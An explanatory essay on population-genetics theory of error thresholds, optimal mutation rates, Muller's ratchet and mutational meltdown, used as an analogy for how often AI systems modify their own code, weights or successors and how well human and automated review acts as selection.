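# Optimal mutation rates and error thresholds as analogues for AI self-modification rates

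## Mutation, self-modification and the question that links them

Most arbitrary changes to a working system harm it or make no difference, but a system that never changes cannot improve. How often, and how much, should a system change itself? Population genetics, the mathematical study of how heritable differences spread or vanish in a population, has exact answers to some versions of this question for living things. One is the error threshold, the mutation rate above which natural selection can no longer maintain the fittest sequence. Another is the optimal mutation rate, at which a population gains fitness fastest. The same question arises for AI systems because they now write much of the code that developers use to build later AI systems.

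*Population size interacts with reproductive longevity to shape the germline mutation rate* (Zhu, Beichman and Harris, 2024) describes a biological trade-off in which low mutation rates may slow a species' adaptation to new challenges, while high rates may stop a well-adapted population from maintaining its fitness. Keeping the rate low also takes energy and part of the genome, because an organism needs machinery to repair its DNA.

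### Genomes, mutation and selection

A genome is all of an organism's hereditary information. In DNA, it is a long sequence of sites, each holding one of four chemical letters. An organism copies its genome very accurately but not perfectly when it reproduces, and a mutation is a heritable difference between the parent's genome and the copy. The simplest kind, a base substitution, replaces one letter with another. Other mutations insert letters, delete them, or reverse a whole stretch.

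Fitness is the expected number of copies that a variant leaves. When variants differ in fitness, selection increases the fitter variants' share of the population. Even if one variant leaves only 1% more copies per generation than its rival, the ratio between them doubles about every 70 generations.

Biologists often picture this as a fitness landscape, which assigns a fitness to every possible genome. A genome of only 1,000 letters has 4¹⁰⁰⁰ possible versions, each with 3,000 neighbours that differ from it by a single substitution. If fitness is height, a population that has been under selection for a long time sits near the top of a hill, and most steps from there lead down or along level ground. The picture is useful but can mislead, because we form our intuitions about hills in two dimensions and a real fitness landscape has thousands.

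Arbitrary changes also tend to do harm for a more mechanical reason. Lafond, Saravanakumar and colleagues explain it in *Reproductive mode and the evolution of mutation rate* for the genes that keep DNA copying accurate, though the logic is general. Many different changes can disable a gene, such as a wrong letter at a critical site, a premature stop signal, or an inserted letter that shifts the reading of everything after it. Far fewer changes can restore a disabled gene, and if the whole gene has gone, a single mutation is unlikely to bring it back.

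Harmful mutations outnumber beneficial ones, but as Zhu and colleagues point out, most mutations are neutral or only weakly harmful. Selection is a poor filter for mutations with small effects, because in a finite population luck also decides which individuals reproduce, and a slightly better genome can die out with an unlucky carrier. The resulting random change in the frequency of variants is called genetic drift.

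The strength of drift depends on the effective population size, Ne. This is the size at which an idealised population, where each generation draws its parents at random from the one before, would drift as much as the real population. Ne is often much smaller than the actual number of individuals. As a rule of thumb, selection controls a mutation's fate only if the mutation changes fitness by more than about 1/(2Ne). With an Ne of 10,000, this threshold is one part in 20,000, and a slightly harmful mutation below it spreads or disappears almost as if it had no effect.

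For mutations with no effect on fitness there is an exact result, which Lafond and colleagues credit to Motoo Kimura and Tomoko Ohta. Take a population with N copies of the genome, and let u be the chance that copying alters a given site. Each generation then produces Nu new mutants at that site. Every copy now present is equally likely to become the ancestor of the whole future population, so each new mutant has a chance of 1/N of taking over. Multiply the two and N cancels:

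Nu × 1/N = u

Neutral changes, which selection does not act on, therefore become established at the rate at which copying produces them, regardless of population size.

Recombination mixes genetic material from different genomes, as when two parents each contribute part of a child's DNA. Without it, a genome passes to the next generation as a single block. When a beneficial mutation spreads, any harmful mutations in the same genome spread with it, which biologists call hitchhiking. Recombination can separate these mutations, so that selection can favour the beneficial one without also spreading the harmful ones.

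### Two mutation rates

The per-site mutation rate, u, is the chance that copying alters a given position in the genome in one generation. The genomic mutation rate, U, is the expected number of mutations in the whole genome per generation, so U = uL for a genome of length L.

Suppose that L is 1,000 and u is 0.001. Then U is 1, but the number of errors varies from copy to copy. The chance that a copy has no errors is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. Roughly another 37% of copies have one error, and the remaining 26% have two or more. If the genome doubles in length while u stays the same, U rises to 2 and only about 14% of copies are perfect. A value of u that is low enough for a short genome can therefore be too high for a long one, and the error threshold expresses this relation as a formula.

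Real per-site rates are far lower than 0.001, and they vary enormously. Lafond and colleagues give these figures for base substitutions per site per generation:

| Organism | u |
|---|---|
| Humans | 1.2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| *Arabidopsis thaliana*, a plant of the mustard family | 7.4 × 10⁻⁹ |
| *Chlamydomonas reinhardtii*, a single-celled green alga | 9.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| *Tetrahymena thermophila*, a single-celled ciliate | 7.6 × 10⁻¹² |

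The human rate is one error in about 83 million sites, and the *Tetrahymena* rate is one in about 130 billion. A child inherits about six billion letters from its parents, so even the human rate produces around 70 new substitutions in every child. These rates leave out insertions, deletions and rearrangements, which can matter more than substitutions. In a yeast experiment that Lafond and colleagues discuss, insertions and deletions made up 16% of the mutations in the ancestral strain, but about 80% or more in two lines that had evolved higher mutation rates.

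### What a self-modifying system changes

Self-modification here means a change that an AI system makes to its own weights, code or training process, or to those of its successor. The weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that training adjusts and that determine how a model responds. The code includes the programs that train and run the model, as well as scaffolding, the software that gives the model instructions, tools and memory and lets it act as an agent. Designing a successor involves all of these and the choice of training data.

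These are very different things to alter. An engineer can read an edit to the scaffolding line by line and undo it in seconds. Further training can change billions of weights at once, and a person can interpret hardly any of them. A successor may share no weights with its predecessor.

According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, its model Claude had written more than 80% of the code that the company was merging into its codebase as of May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. People still chose the goals and decided which results to trust. Anthropic uses the term "recursive self-improvement" only for a system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy, and says no such system exists yet.

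Later figures support this. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude completed most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. The evidence for independent discovery is weaker. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) tested whether recent models could find, without help, a training technique as good as one from a human-written paper they had never seen. The best attempts achieved 15% of the paper's gain, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. So at present, people and models modify the next version together, and people do much of the selecting.

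### Three meanings of "rate"

Biologists usually use "mutation rate" to mean mutations per generation. For an AI system, "rate" could mean any of three quantities, and an argument about one may not hold for the others.

The number of changes per version is the closest analogue of U. If forty edits separate one release of an agent's scaffolding from the next, the number is forty. Changes to weights are much harder to count, because one training run alters nearly all of them together and it is not clear whether that is one change or billions.

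Step size is how far a single change moves a system from its previous version. Renaming a thousand variables may leave a system's behaviour unchanged, while a single new training objective may transform it. U does not measure step size, since a population can have a few large mutations per generation or many that barely matter.

Versions per unit of time is a matter of the clock, and biology has a neat example of how much confusion it can cause. Zhu and colleagues split the mammalian mutation rate into a part that accumulates before puberty and a part that grows with every year between puberty and reproduction:

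rate per generation = early part + years after puberty × yearly part

For humans, they put the early part at 6.35 × 10⁻⁹ per site and the yearly part, for eggs and sperm together, at 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁰. Parents who conceive 17 years after puberty therefore pass on mutations at a rate of about 1.2 × 10⁻⁸. For mice, the early part is 3.75 × 10⁻⁹ and the yearly part is 1.64 × 10⁻⁹, with a wide margin of error on the yearly figure. A mouse that breeds half a year after puberty has a rate of about 4.6 × 10⁻⁹. Mice therefore mutate almost five times as fast as humans per year of adult life, but less than half as fast per generation.

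Published measures of AI progress tend to mix the three. The Rundown AI reports that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found Anthropic's benchmark scores on clearly defined tasks rising at 1.9 times their historical rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). That speed-up could come from more changes in each version, bolder changes or quicker releases, and causes other than AI could also have contributed. METR judged that AI assistance likely explained most of it, but METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The eightfold rise in code per engineer per day that Anthropic reports is ambiguous in the same way, and the company thinks the number overstates the real gain.

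Developers can also adjust one quantity and leave the others alone. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment while it tightened security. The pause delayed the next version but did not make the change between versions any smaller. A delay to one line of models also need not slow the others. When OpenAI placed further restrictions on its Astra models in August, the computing power used for their reinforcement learning fell by 59% in a week, but OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) shows that about 85% of the freed computing power went to other models.

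The standard equations of population genetics measure time in generations, not calendar time. By those equations, a system that produces versions twice as fast is no closer, per version, to losing its function. But this assumes that selection keeps up. Bacteria that divide faster still undergo full selection in every generation, whereas a human reviewer has a fixed number of hours in the day. Anthropic expects review to become the bottleneck if people cannot read code as fast as Claude writes it. A developer who refuses to wait for the reviewers then gets more versions per month, with less selection on each.

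### A first correspondence

Few authors have compared the two fields explicitly, so the following pairing is a hypothesis and not an established result.

| Population genetics | Self-modifying AI system |
|---|---|
| Genome | Weights, code, scaffolding and training process |
| Mutation | A modification |
| Generation | The step from one version to the next |
| Fitness | The score by which versions stay or go |
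| Selection | Checks, meaning any test or judgement that decides whether a modification stays |
| Genetic drift | Chance in noisy test results |
| Recombination | The merging of changes from separate branches of development |

Mutation and selection have a close counterpart in a test that Anthropic repeats with each model it releases. The model receives code that trains a small AI model and must make that code run as fast as possible while still passing fixed correctness checks. It rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. Speed corresponds to fitness, and the correctness checks remove variants that no longer work. The model alters a small program rather than itself, but the process has the same structure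 of repeated variation and selection.

Checks also resemble selection in that they let some errors through. At Anthropic, a version of Claude now reviews proposed changes to the codebase before they merge. When the company ran this reviewer on old changes, it found that the reviewer would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the claude.ai website. Engineers had missed these bugs, so catching a third is a real gain, but the reviewer would still have missed about two thirds.

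To illustrate the counterpart to drift with invented numbers, suppose a developer tests each new version on 200 tasks and the current one succeeds at 80% of them. Chance typically moves such a score by nearly three percentage points, so a modification that lowers the true success rate by half a point will pass almost as often as one that does nothing. The table omits effective population size because its counterpart is much harder to identify. It could correspond to the number of versions a developer runs side by side or to the amount of testing each version gets, and those two would lead to different predictions.

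The theorems can apply to systems without DNA, but they require copies that inherit the changes made to their predecessors, and some versions that do better than others. Many of them also assume that changes arise regardless of whether they will help. The analogy to AI is weakest here, because engineers and models usually propose changes for a reason.

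## The error threshold

In 1971 Manfred Eigen, a chemist studying the origin of life, worked out how long a self-copying molecule can be before copying errors destroy the information in it. His formula relates this maximum length to the error rate and the strength of selection. Most later work on the error threshold either extends the formula or disputes how far it applies.

### Eigen's derivation

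Imagine a very large population of sequences, each L sites long. One of them, the master sequence, reproduces σ times as fast as any other, and all the others reproduce equally fast. Copying gets each site wrong with probability u, independently of the other sites, so a copy of the master is perfect with probability

Q = (1 − u)^L

Let x be the master's share of the population. For every 1 − x copies that the other sequences leave, the master leaves σx, of which a fraction Q are perfect. Eigen ignored back mutation, the chance that a damaged sequence mutates back into the master. This is reasonable for a long sequence, because very few of its possible changes undo an earlier error. The master's share in the next generation is then

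x′ = σQx / (σx + 1 − x)

When the master is rare, the denominator is close to 1, and each generation multiplies the master's share by about σQ. The master therefore persists only if σQ exceeds 1. Otherwise it loses more copies to error than its faster reproduction can replace, and its share shrinks to zero.

For small u, ln(1 − u) is close to −u, so taking logarithms of σQ > 1 gives a limit on length:

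L < ln σ / u

Since the genomic mutation rate U equals uL, the same condition reads U < ln σ. Below the limit, the master's share settles where x′ equals x, which gives

x = (σQ − 1) / (σ − 1)

Suppose the master reproduces ten times as fast as the rest and copying gets one site in a hundred wrong. Then ln σ is 2.3 and the limit is about 230 sites. At a length of 100 sites, Q is 0.366 and the master's share is 2.66/9, or about 30%. If the population starts with only masters, their share falls to 37% after one generation, 31% after two and 30% after three. The master's share is under 4% at 200 sites and about one in 8,500 at 229. At 230 sites, the master cannot persist.

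The maximum length grows only with the logarithm of the advantage σ, so doubling it requires either halving the error rate or raising σ from 10 to 100. A master that is only 10% better than its rivals can maintain fewer than ten sites at this error rate. If the same arithmetic applied to self-modification, making fewer harmful changes per version would protect a system far better than widening the gap in score between good and bad versions. This inference from the formula depends on the landscape that Eigen assumed.

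Ignoring back mutation makes the formula only slightly less accurate. Schuster, in *Evolution on “realistic” fitness landscapes* (2012), compared the formula with full numerical solutions for sequences of 50 sites in a two-letter alphabet, again with σ = 10. The formula puts the critical error rate at 0.0450. In the full solution, the master sequence's share drops below 1% at 0.0436 and below 0.01% at 0.0453. Beyond that point the population spreads almost evenly over all 2⁵⁰ (about a million billion) possible sequences. Schuster calls the close agreement fortuitous, but proves that the exact share at the threshold shrinks to zero as sequences get longer, as the formula predicts.

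Real populations have far too few members to spread evenly across all possible sequences. *Lethal Mutagenesis, Error Thresholds, and the Fight Against Viruses* (Schuster, 2011) describes a population beyond the threshold as breaking up into clones that wander through these sequences at random. Fitness no longer influences where they go, and in the long run a descendant's sequence is unrelated to its ancestor's.

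### Eigen's paradox

Modern cells copy DNA very accurately because their enzymes detect and correct errors, a process called proofreading. Encoding such enzymes takes a long sequence, since a protein of 300 amino acids requires 900 letters. Before proofreading existed, copying was presumably crude, and with u = 0.01 and σ = 10 no genome could exceed 230 letters. A genome therefore could not grow long enough to encode proofreading enzymes unless proofreading already existed.

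Living viruses show a milder form of the same dependence. *The Role of the Flavivirus Replicase in Viral Diversity and Adaptation* (2022) puts the error rate of RNA viruses at about one in 10,000 letters and notes that only the coronaviruses among them have proofreading. A flavivirus genome has about 11,000 letters, so each copy contains roughly one error. By Eigen's formula, the master sequence would survive only if it reproduced about three times as fast as the average mutant. Coronaviruses have genomes of about 30,000 letters, among the longest of any RNA virus.

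One way out of the paradox is that many errors do no damage. If a fraction λ of them leaves the molecule's function intact, only the remaining errors count, and the limit rises to

L < ln σ / (u(1 − λ))

If three quarters of errors are harmless, the limit rises from 230 sites to 920. Bull, Meyers and Lachmann (2005), in *Quasispecies Made Simple*, cite a similar estimate for ribozymes, RNA molecules that speed up chemical reactions as enzymes do. The high proportion of harmless changes in real ribozymes implied that a primitive RNA organism could have had a substantially larger genome than researchers had thought. In that case, the population preserves the function while the exact sequence drifts.

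Eigen and Schuster proposed the hypercycle, a ring of short sequences in which each one helps copy the next, so that the ring as a whole holds more information than any member could. These rings are vulnerable to parasites, which are sequences that get copied but don't help copy others. Other researchers have proposed that compartments enclosed the early molecules, so that selection removed whole groups with too many parasites. Copying accuracy may also have improved in small steps, with each slightly better copier allowing a slightly longer genome, which could then encode a better copier.

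### Small populations

Eigen's equations treat the population as infinite, so the master sequence can persist even when it makes up only a billionth of the population. In a real population, the last copy can disappear by chance. Woodcock and Higgs (1996), in *Population Evolution on a Multiplicative Single-Peak Fitness Landscape*, studied this with N individuals, each with L genes. Every gene was either favourable or unfavourable, and each unfavourable gene multiplied fitness by 1 − s.

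When s is close to 1, only the fittest individuals leave any offspring. As long as one perfect genome exists, the whole next generation descends from perfect genomes, and on average N(1 − u)^L of its members are perfect too. The perfect genome comes under threat when this number falls to one:

N(1 − u)^L = 1

Taking logarithms gives a critical U of about ln N. Selection here is as strong as it can be, so the number of copies sets the limit instead of Eigen's ln σ. The limit grows logarithmically with N, as Eigen's does with σ, so a population of 10,000 tolerates only twice the U of a population of 100. With N = 1 the limit is zero, so a single line of descent with no stored copies has no protection against even one harmful error.

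For N = L = 100, the formula predicts a critical u of 0.045. In the simulations, the population began to leave the optimum earlier, at 0.03 to 0.035. Woodcock and Higgs also calculated that the perfect genome was almost always present at u = 0.025 and almost never at 0.045. The population leaves early because the formula uses the average number of perfect copies per generation, while the actual number varies. When the average is one, a generation contains none about 37% of the time. Even at 0.035, where the average is nearly three, the chance of none is about 6%, so the perfect genome is lost every 18 generations or so. The population must then wait for a back mutation to restore it.

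Because the change is gradual in finite populations, Woodcock and Higgs prefer to reserve the term "error threshold" for infinite populations, where the equations have a true break. They credit Bonhoeffer and Stadler with a very similar argument in 1993. Even below the critical mutation rate, a finite population without recombination can decay slowly through Muller's ratchet.

### Landscapes with and without a threshold

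In Eigen's landscape, a sequence with one error is as unfit as a sequence with fifty. Selection therefore does not keep mutants near the peak, and once the master sequence is lost, there is no fitness gradient leading the population back to it. Schuster compared this single-peak landscape with four others in which fitness also depends only on the number of errors.

| Landscape | Effect of errors on fitness | Sharp threshold? |
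|---|---|---|
| Single-peak | Any number of errors lowers fitness to the same level | Yes |
| Hyperbolic | The first error costs about half of the total loss, later ones less and less | Yes |
| Step-linear | Each error costs the same until fitness reaches a floor | Yes, if the floor is close enough to the peak |
| Additive | Each error subtracts the same amount, with no floor short of the maximum number of errors | No |
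| Multiplicative | Each error multiplies fitness by the same factor | No |

For the step-linear landscape with 100 sites, Schuster found a sharp threshold when fitness reached its floor within 35 errors. The transition softened when the floor was further away, and disappeared when it was at around 45 errors.

The master sequence can become rare at error rates well below any threshold. On the single-peak landscape with 100 sites and σ = 10, its share fell to 1% at an error rate of 0.022, just below the predicted threshold of 0.0228. On the step-linear landscape, its share fell to 1% at 0.011, although the sharp transition came at a higher error rate than on the single-peak landscape. Between 0.011 and that transition, most of the population consisted of sequences with a few errors, which were still much fitter than random ones.

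Populations on a multiplicative landscape have no error threshold because each site contributes to fitness independently and reaches its own balance between mutation and selection, whatever the length of the genome. In Woodcock and Higgs's exact solution for an infinite population, about 9% of sites are in the wrong state when the per-site mutation rate is 0.001 and each error reduces fitness by 1%. With a genome of 1,000 sites, practically every individual has some errors, but about 91% of its sites are correct. Doubling the mutation rate increases the proportion of errors without causing a sudden collapse. If AI systems degrade in this way, their developers should expect heavy modification to reduce quality gradually, whereas on a landscape closer to a single peak, a collapse would come with little warning.

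Mathematicians have since established where Eigen's formula holds. In *Making Evolution Rigorous*, Vishnoi (2013) proved that a sharp threshold exists when at most k sequences are fitter than the rest and none is more than c times as fit. Up to constant factors, the critical rate lies between ln(c/ε)/L and ln(ckL/ε)/L, where ε measures how close to uniform the population must be to count as having lost its information. The proof needs a restriction like this because some fitness landscapes have no threshold short of completely random copying. Vishnoi also notes that researchers have never agreed on a definition of the error threshold.

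Bratus, Novozhilov and Semenov (2017), in *Rigorous mathematical analysis of the quasispecies model*, warn against concluding from Eigen's formula that the maximum length is always inversely proportional to the error rate. The same three mathematicians had found, in *On the behavior of the leading eigenvalue of Eigen’s evolutionary matrices* (2014), that his estimate is only an upper bound for other landscapes and can be very inaccurate. They conjectured a more general rule for the critical rate u*, where one exists:

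(1 − u*)^L = average fitness of all possible sequences / highest fitness

On a single-peak landscape, nearly all sequences have the background fitness, so the right-hand side is 1/σ, which gives Eigen's result. On other landscapes, the ratio of average to peak fitness can shrink as sequences get longer. If each added site reduces this ratio by the same factor, the critical rate does not depend on length.

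Lethal mutations can remove the error threshold, because dead mutants do not compete with the master. Wagner and Krall proved in 1993 that a chain of increasingly damaged genotypes, all mutating at the same rate, has a threshold only if fitness never falls below some positive floor. But Bull and colleagues describe a model with lethal mutations that has a threshold, because its genotypes differ in how often mutation harms them. So lethal mutations do not rule out a threshold as a general rule, although some virologists have concluded that viruses, which have many such mutations, cannot have one in Eigen's sense.

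The sharpness and location of the threshold also depend on assumptions about back mutation and recombination. If any back mutation occurs, the master never disappears completely from an infinite population, so Bull and colleagues find no strict threshold, though this hardly matters in practice when back mutation is rare. Recombination can lower the mutation rate at which the threshold occurs, because near the threshold almost every potential partner of a perfect genome is a mutant, and recombining with a mutant tends to spoil the perfect genome.

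### Losing the best sequence and dying out

Eigen's equations track shares of a population, which always add up to one, so they cannot show a population going extinct. Bull and colleagues separate the two outcomes with a model of two genotypes. A₁ is fitter, and its mutant offspring become A₂. The mutant offspring of A₂ die. Each genotype's replacement rate is its fitness multiplied by the fraction of its offspring that do not mutate.

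In one of their examples, A₁ has a fitness of 3 and loses a fraction 2μ of its offspring to mutation, while A₂ has a fitness of 2 and loses a fraction μ. The replacement rates are 3(1 − 2μ) and 2(1 − μ), which both equal 1.5 at μ = 0.25. Above that rate, A₂ displaces A₁. Quasispecies theorists call this displacement an error catastrophe, but the population keeps growing. It goes extinct only above μ = 0.5, where the replacement rate of A₂ falls below 1.

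Extinction can also come before the error threshold. If the fitnesses are 1.5 and 1.1, A₁ stops replacing itself at μ = 0.17. A₂ cannot replace itself at that rate either, so the population dies out before μ reaches 0.21, where A₂ would overtake A₁. This order is possible because the error threshold depends on how the genotypes compare with each other, while extinction depends on whether any of them can replace itself.

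Schuster gives a condition for the extinction of a virus that Bull and two other colleagues derived in 2007. Let U_d be the number of harmful mutations per genome per replication and R the average number of infectious offspring that one infected cell would otherwise produce. The population dies out if

R × e^(−U_d) < 1

which means that U_d exceeds ln R. A virus with an R of 1,000 can therefore tolerate up to about seven harmful mutations per genome. The factor e^(−U_d) is the fraction of copies that escape damage, just as Q is in Eigen's derivation. All three limits compare that fraction with something that multiplies the survivors: the advantage σ over rivals, the number N of copies in a small population, or the number R of offspring.

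In 2010, Tejero and colleagues modelled error thresholds and extinction together, using Eigen's equations with a death rate and a class of lethal mutants. According to Schuster, as the mutation rate rises, a virus with few sites where mutations are lethal crosses the error threshold before going extinct, while one with many such sites goes extinct without crossing it.

### Ribavirin and poliovirus

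RNA viruses make about one error per genome, which led Eigen's followers to suspect that they live close to the error threshold. Schuster suggests that this is because a virus must keep changing to escape its host's defences, so evolution pushes its mutation rate towards the highest tolerable value. A drug that raised the rate a little further might then destroy the virus, a strategy known as lethal mutagenesis.

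Crotty, Cameron and Andino tested the error threshold in 2001 by treating poliovirus with ribavirin, a widely used antiviral drug. Ribavirin resembles a building block of RNA, so the virus builds it into new copies of its genome. There it can pair with either of two letters, causing errors in the next round of copying. Without the drug, each genome of 7,441 letters carried about two mutations. At the highest dose it carried about 15, and the production of infectious virus fell by more than 99%. The team presented the result as a direct demonstration of error catastrophe.

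Bull and colleagues accept that mutation can kill the virus but reject the interpretation that the experiment showed an error catastrophe. In an error catastrophe, a hardier self-sustaining genotype replaces another, whereas the experiment showed only that heavily mutated genomes stop working. Such a large fall in infectivity also doesn't require a threshold. If every mutation has the same chance of ruining a genome, each additional one reduces infectivity by a constant factor. At a chance of one in three, 13 extra mutations would leave about 0.5% of genomes working. *Lethal Mutagenesis of Poliovirus Mediated by a Mutagenic Pyrimidine Analogue* reports this pattern for a different mutagen, with the logarithm of the amount of infectious virus falling linearly as the number of mutagen molecules in the genome rises.

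Researchers also dispute whether ribavirin works mainly by causing mutations. The evidence is good for poliovirus. A single altered amino acid in the virus's copying enzyme makes it resistant to the drug, and virology.ws' *Pushing viruses over the error threshold* reports that the altered enzyme makes fewer errors even without the drug. The evidence is weaker for other viruses. *Lethal Mutagenesis of RNA Viruses and Approved Drugs with Antiviral Mutagenic Activity* (2022) calls the drug's mechanism largely elusive, since ribavirin also blocks a human enzyme that makes building blocks for RNA, alters the immune response and interferes with protein production. *Hydrogen Bonding (Base Pairing) in Antiviral Activity* (2023) cites repeated findings that error-prone copying may not explain ribavirin's effect on yellow fever virus and its relatives.

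Evidence that mutagens can eliminate viruses has nevertheless grown. Ortega-Prieto, Sheldon and colleagues (2013), in *Extinction of Hepatitis C Virus by Ribavirin in Hepatoma Cells*, drove hepatitis C virus to extinction in cultured liver cancer cells and found that lethal mutagenesis contributed. *Favipiravir elicits antiviral mutagenesis during virus replication in vivo* (2014) extended the evidence to living animals with a second drug. Both studies bear on extinction rather than on the error threshold itself. Bull and colleagues wrote in 2005 that nobody had yet demonstrated an error threshold experimentally, and thought that RNA molecules evolving in test tubes offered the best chance of doing so.

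Schuster defends the older theory on practical grounds, arguing that viruses face such strong selection from their hosts that a population past the error threshold will almost certainly die out soon, and that "lethal mutagenesis" should therefore cover both routes to extinction. He also expects Eigen's model to be easier to extend with the chemistry of particular drugs, although he concedes that neither model yet helps with designing them. The distinction between crossing the threshold and dying out matters more for AI than for a patient, because a line of AI systems could survive indefinitely after losing its best design, and its survival would hide the fact that it was now using a worse one.

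### Survival of the flattest

The genotype that takes over beyond an error threshold has lower fitness but suffers less from mutation. Biologists call this survival of the flattest because the fitness landscape around that genotype is flatter. On a tall, narrow peak, most mutants are much less fit than their parents, while on a low, broad one they are nearly as fit. Under heavy mutation, the genotype whose whole family of mutants has the highest average fitness takes over.

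Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, gives a formula for bell-shaped peaks. Let h be the height of a peak and ν the square of the typical size of a mutation divided by the square of the peak's width. In a space of d dimensions, a population centred on the peak grows by this factor in each generation:

h × (2 / (2 + ν + √(ν² + 4ν)))^(d/2)

A two-dimensional fitness landscape might have a narrow peak with height 10 and width 1, and a broad peak with height 5 and width 10. If mutations have a typical size of 0.1, a population grows by a factor of 9.0 on the narrow peak and 4.95 on the broad one, so selection favors the narrow peak. If their typical size is 1, the factors are 3.8 and 4.5, and selection favors the broad peak even though it is half as high.

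The number of dimensions has a large effect, because a mutation can go wrong in each one. With 20 dimensions, the broad peak wins by 4.5 to 3.7 even at a mutation size of 0.1. Real genomes and AI systems have far more than 20 dimensions, though only some of them matter to fitness. Harris derives the formula by assuming that mutations are equally likely in opposite directions, and considers this assumption inappropriate for AI systems that design their own descendants.

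In 2001 Wilke, Wang and colleagues ran an early test with digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves with random errors inside a simulated computer. They evolved 40 pairs of populations, each pair from its own ancestor, with one population mutating four times as fast as the other. In 12 pairs, the dominant program from the low-mutation population copied itself more than 1.5 times as fast as the dominant program from the high-mutation population. When the two programs from each of these 12 pairs competed over a range of mutation rates, the faster one always won at low rates and the slower one, which was more robust to mutation, always won at high rates.

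Comas, Moya and González-Candelas repeated such competitions in 2005 with digital organisms of 54 to 272 instructions. The flatter strain won consistently at high mutation rates even in populations of only 250, and population size had little influence on the mutation rate at which the advantage switched.

In 2007, Sanjuán and colleagues found the same reversal in a living system, using two populations of vesicular stomatitis virus, which infects livestock. One population replicated faster and the other tolerated mutations better. The faster one outcompeted the robust one under ordinary conditions, but the robust one prevailed when the researchers added chemicals that cause mutations. A virus can therefore resist a mutagenic drug through robustness, as well as through the more accurate copying that protected poliovirus.

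A landscape can have several such transitions. Bull and colleagues simulated genomes of 40 sites whose fitness fell in a series of plateaus. As the mutation rate rose, the population moved from the top plateau to the third, which covered five to 14 errors, skipping the second, which covered only one to four. At a still higher rate, it dropped to the fourth plateau, at 15 to 31 errors. The second plateau had higher fitness than the third but was too narrow to hold a population at any mutation rate.

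Schuster found similar replacements on landscapes with randomly scattered fitness values, where one master sequence suddenly replaced another at a critical mutation rate. Some masters persisted up to the error threshold. They typically belonged to clusters of four closely related, high-fitness sequences, so many of the mutants each one produced were other members of the cluster.

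## Errors that selection does not remove

A population can lose function at mutation rates far below the error threshold. In a finite population, slightly harmful mutations sometimes spread by chance. Selection also doesn't act on mutations that affect only functions an organism isn't using.

### Muller's ratchet

The first problem is Muller's ratchet, which the geneticist Hermann Muller described in 1964. *Biological evolution through mutation, selection, and drift* credits Joseph Felsenstein with naming it ten years later. Without recombination, offspring inherit all of their parent's mutations and sometimes add new ones. If by chance none of the undamaged genomes leaves an undamaged copy in one generation, the best genomes left carry one harmful mutation each. This loss is called a click of the ratchet. In time, a second click can remove those genomes too, leaving the best with two harmful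 mutations each.

The risk of a click depends on how many undamaged genomes there are, which John Haigh estimated in 1978. His model has N individuals, and each mutation multiplies fitness by 1 − s. Every offspring also gains new harmful mutations, U of them on average. Etheridge, Pfaffelhuber and Wakolbinger (2007), in *How often does the ratchet click?*, explain why the number of mutations per genome then follows a Poisson distribution, the usual pattern for counts of independent rare events. In each generation, selection multiplies the mean m of this distribution by 1 − s, and mutation adds U. The mean stops changing when

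m = m(1 − s) + U

which gives m = U/s. In a Poisson distribution, the chance of a count of zero is exp(−m), so the expected number of undamaged genomes is

n₀ = N·exp(−U/s)

With N = 10,000 and s = 0.05, raising U fivefold cuts this number by a factor of about 3,000:

| U | Average mutations per genome (U/s) | Undamaged genomes (n₀) | γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2 | 1,353 | 0.29 |
| 0.25 | 5 | 67 | 0.64 |
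| 0.5 | 10 | 0.45 | 1.17 |

The last column uses a rule of thumb from Etheridge and colleagues that predicts the ratchet's speed from γ = U/(s ln(NU)). Clicks are extremely rare when γ is below 0.5 and very frequent when γ is above 1. Between those values, the time between clicks is roughly proportional to n₀.

Setting n₀ to one gives a critical U of s ln N, or 0.46 in this example. Woodcock and Higgs's limit for the strongest possible selection was ln N, which is 9.2 here. Making each mutation mildly harmful instead lowers the limit twentyfold, because a mutation that reduces fitness by 5% persists for about 20 generations on average, and its carriers gain other mutations in the meantime.

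A low mutation rate delays Muller's ratchet but does not stop it. *Muller's ratchet clicks in finite time* (2013) proves that in a model with no beneficial mutations, the ratchet is certain to click eventually for any population size, any mutation rate above zero and any degree of harm from the mutations. The wait can be so long that the click has no practical importance.

Researchers have seen the ratchet's effects in laboratory populations of RNA molecules, RNA viruses, bacteria and yeast, according to *Muller's Ratchet and compensatory mutation in Caenorhabditis briggsae mitochondrial genome evolution*. The model's predictions for wild species are less reliable. *Quantifying the threat of extinction from Muller's ratchet* calculates that the ratchet should have driven the Amazon molly, an asexual fish, extinct within a few thousand years, but the species appears to be much older. Either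 the estimates of its mutation rate or age are wrong, or something missing from the simple model protects it.

### Mutational meltdown

The ratchet can lower fitness for a long time without reducing a population's size, because many organisms produce more offspring than their environment can support. Lansch-Justen, Cusseddu and colleagues (2022), in *The extinction time under mutational meltdown driven by high mutation rates*, modelled a population that can't exceed K individuals. An undamaged individual leaves w₀ offspring on average, and each mutation multiplies that number by 1 − s. The population stays near K until the average number of mutations reaches

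c = ln w₀ / |ln(1 − s)|

Beyond this point the average individual no longer replaces itself, and the population collapses. Biologists call this mutational meltdown.

If K = 1,000, w₀ = 2, s = 0.005 and U = 1, then by these formulas the last undamaged genome disappears after about seven generations, when the average genome carries about seven mutations. The critical number c is 138. Since the average can rise by at most one mutation per generation, the population stays at about 1,000 for at least another 130 generations. During that time, the average number of offspring that each individual could leave falls from nearly two to one, so tracking only the population's size would miss most of the damage. The population then dies out in about 53 generations.

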